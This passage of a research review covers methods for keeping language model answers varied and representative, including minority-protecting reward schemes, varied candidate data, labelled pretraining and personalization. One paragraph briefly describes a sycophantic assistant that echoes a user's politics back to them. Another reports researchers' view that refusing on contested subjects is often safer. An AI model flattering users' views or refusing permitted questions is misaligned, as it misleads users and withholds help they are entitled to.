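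The method can protect a minority without preserving diversity, however. Suppose two groups each get a benefit of 1 from their own favourite answer and nothing from the other's. Ignoring the KL penalty, the method gives each answer half the time, even if one group makes up only 1% of users, so each group gets an average benefit of 0.5. But if a bland third answer gives everyone a benefit of 0.6, the method always gives that answer.

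The method also has to compare how well it serves different groups, but preference data don't provide a common scale. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores for answers to one prompt doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst served. In the earlier college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant lowers richer students' score by 1 and raises poorer students' score by 10. If leaving the grant out counts as zero for both groups, the method never mentions it, because doing so would put richer students at −1. The method mentions the grant 91% of the time if each group's preferred answer counts as zero instead.

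There are practical difficulties too. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

### More varied answers for raters to compare

Raters can't reveal a preference for an answer they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If the model that writes the candidate answers produces only secular ones, raters' choices can't show what religious users want.

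To see how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as tradition versus secular reason, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Their choices varied widely within each country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reason and self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of people's scores.

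Sampling four answers from one model in the usual way produced at least one with traditional values 15% of the time and at least one emphasizing security 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The prompt did not name these values, so the models could express them but seldom did by default.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether tuning could teach a model such preferences. A judge based on GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favoured one value, and later compared the tuned model with the original. Models tuned on ordinary candidate answers beat the original only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models tuned on deliberately varied answers from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time.

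Varied candidates therefore make a minority's preferences easier to learn, but they don't guarantee a varied assistant. In these tests, the simulated raters for each model all shared one value. A developer who pools real raters' choices into a single reward can still end up with a model that nearly always sides with the majority.

The researchers built the Community Alignment dataset this way. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which helps with methods like the one by Halpern and colleagues that need data on how raters split on each pair.

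### Training text with labels

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also change the base model's training data. They insert short labels before passages, such as "TOPIC: family relationships", so that the model learns to predict what a passage will be about before it predicts the passage. During supervised fine-tuning, the example answers come with labels, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Its range of topics, places and characters should therefore stay as wide as before, while it learns to write better answers about them. In use, the model writes labels first and then an answer to match.

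The researchers built models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and measured the variety of their stories, using the entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name. The largest ordinary base model scored 8.56. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while the new method scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. The new method's score fell to 7.01 when the model wrote stories without labels. In the 1-billion-parameter model, leaving the labels out of the base model's training lowered the score from 7.67 to 7.06.

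The labelled 2.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the ordinary one. It averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.4% for the ordinary model, and did slightly better on school mathematics problems (36.4% against 35.4%).

This method targets the stage at which Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their variety. It can't restore variety to an existing assistant, because the labels have to be in the base model's training text. The experiments also stopped before preference tuning. If raters favoured stories about certain topics, a later round of tuning could narrow the range of labels too, unless the developer shielded them again. A label for a story's location also wouldn't preserve a range of political views, which would need their own labels.

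Developers who can't retrain the base model can fine-tune it on more varied examples. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's own answers, which brought the variety of the models' responses to opinion surveys close to that of humans.

### Personalization

An assistant that learns each user's preferences doesn't need to give varied answers to any one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats such personalization as a form of steerable pluralism and lists methods that learn a reward for each user or group from a few examples. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writers and assistants, a fully personalized assistant preserved the full difference between two authors' styles.

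Remembering a user's preferences may suit style better than opinions. An assistant that remembers that someone writes short, blunt emails can keep their writing distinctive. One that remembers their politics may repeat their views back to them, as a sycophantic assistant does, so they would seldom hear an objection. People would still hold different views, but they would learn less from one another. Halpern and colleagues warn of such echo chambers and deliberately use a few shared reward models instead of one for each user.

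Group labels are an easier way to personalize a model, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lead it to stereotype the people in them. An assistant that gives every Brazilian user the same "Brazilian" answer preserves an average difference between countries but reduces the differences among Brazilians.

Research on personalized writing tools can overlook diversity, as a test of one email assistant shows. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that saves users' edits and suggests them again in similar situations. One person in a preliminary study always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a greeting of their own, a habit the tool can store. Sixteen people wrote an email with an ordinary chat assistant and then used the tool, which ran on the same language model. They rated the tool's first drafts 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared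 with 4.3 for the chat assistant's.

The fixed order could account for some of that difference, since people had already practised once. More importantly for homogenization, the study measured quality, time and effort, but not whether different people's emails became less alike. The emails may have become less alike, because users considered about eleven aspects of tone and context with the tool and mentioned fewer than three in their ordinary prompts. However, the tool offered everyone the same list of aspects, which could have made their emails more similar.

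### Who chooses the target

Any method that aims for proportional answers needs a population to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose judgements define success, whether those of everyone, a country or region, or a smaller group. A view that most Americans hold may be rare in Japan, so an assistant used in both countries can't match both populations with one set of proportions. Many open-ended questions have no survey data to match. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets for future work.

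False beliefs are a further problem. If 10% of a population believes that vaccines cause autism, a model that matches the population will say so to one user in ten. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, those with some evidence or substantial public support. But a false belief can have substantial support, and an Overton pluralistic model that includes it risks making it seem as credible as better-supported views. Stating how strong the evidence is for each view would help.

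Stance-distribution matching sets a target only for prompts that the first judge considers relevant. The judge's instructions count a question as relevant if people at the two ends of the divide would reliably answer it differently, so a factual question about climate change could qualify. The model might then vary its account of the facts to fit the target, even though only the priorities are a matter of opinion.

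Halpern and colleagues show how to remove extreme reward models while keeping the rest roughly calibrated. The method filters out unpopular rankings, whether or not they are mistaken, and it filters weakly where people disagree most. In one of their datasets, 63% of raters sided with the majority on average, so any reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater at least 37% of the time. The method is guaranteed to remove only reward models with at least twice the lowest possible disagreement, which here means 74%. A reward model that ranked answers by coin toss would disagree only half the time, so it would stay in.

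On highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer than one that mirrors the population's views. They add that refusing too often makes an assistant less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can still frame a question in one side's favour.

### The price of variety

Even when every answer is reasonable, a model that gives more varied answers does slightly worse with raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, and ordinary tuning produces a model that gives that answer 98% of the time. A developer then trains a second model to give it 60% of the time, matching the raters. If raters compare one random answer from each model, they will choose the narrower model's answer about 54% of the time, counting identical answers as a toss-up. The difference is small, but a developer who releases whichever model wins more comparisons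 will still release the narrower one.

Preserving variety has a greater downside when the less popular answers are worse, not just less popular. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually fell as they increased variety. The results from Springer and colleagues are more promising because their method varies a story's subject without encouraging the model to write less well. This suggests that developers should choose which features of an answer may vary instead of encouraging variety in general.

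### Whether users would stay more varied

A model that perfectly matches the population's opinions can still make its users more alike. In the calculation at the end of the second section, people's ratings of a policy had a variance of 2, and each person moved a fifth of the way towards the position the assistant gave them. Suppose the assistant's positions have the same average and variance as the population's, but the position each person hears is unrelated to their own. The variance of people's ratings still falls, to $0.8^2 \times 2 + 0.2^2 \times 2 = 1.36$. Varying the assistant's positions more at random can't prevent a fall in this example. Even if it argued for a rating of 1 half the time and 7 the other half, the greatest variance the scale allows, the variance of people's ratings would fall to 1.64.

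Matching the assistant's answers to the proportions found among people works much better when people adopt an answer whole, as they might with a treatment, an essay topic or a word. Suppose 60% of people would choose one option on their own, and a fifth of everyone takes the assistant's suggestion instead. If the assistant splits its suggestions 60/40, the overall split stays the same. If it splits them 98/2, 68% of people choose the more popular option. Methods that restore proportional answers are therefore more promising for ideas and choices than for opinions that people adjust by degrees.

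Experiments with users would have to confirm this, because the tests of the new objectives, rewards and datasets described above measured only models' answers or reward models' rankings. A suitable experiment would tune one base model with and without a method such as stance-distribution matching, randomly assign people to the two versions, and compare how varied their writing and beliefs were afterwards. Röttger and colleagues came closest when they had a system choose less exaggerated paragraphs for their writers, but they changed how answers were selected without changing the model's training.

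Some companies have shown interest in the new methods. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, released their dataset for other researchers to use, and several of Springer's co-authors work at Apple. Neither project shows that a widely used assistant relies on such a method. Springer and colleagues' largest model had 2.5 billion parameters, and Meta's researchers trained their test models to favour a single value, an approach they explicitly did not recommend for deployment.
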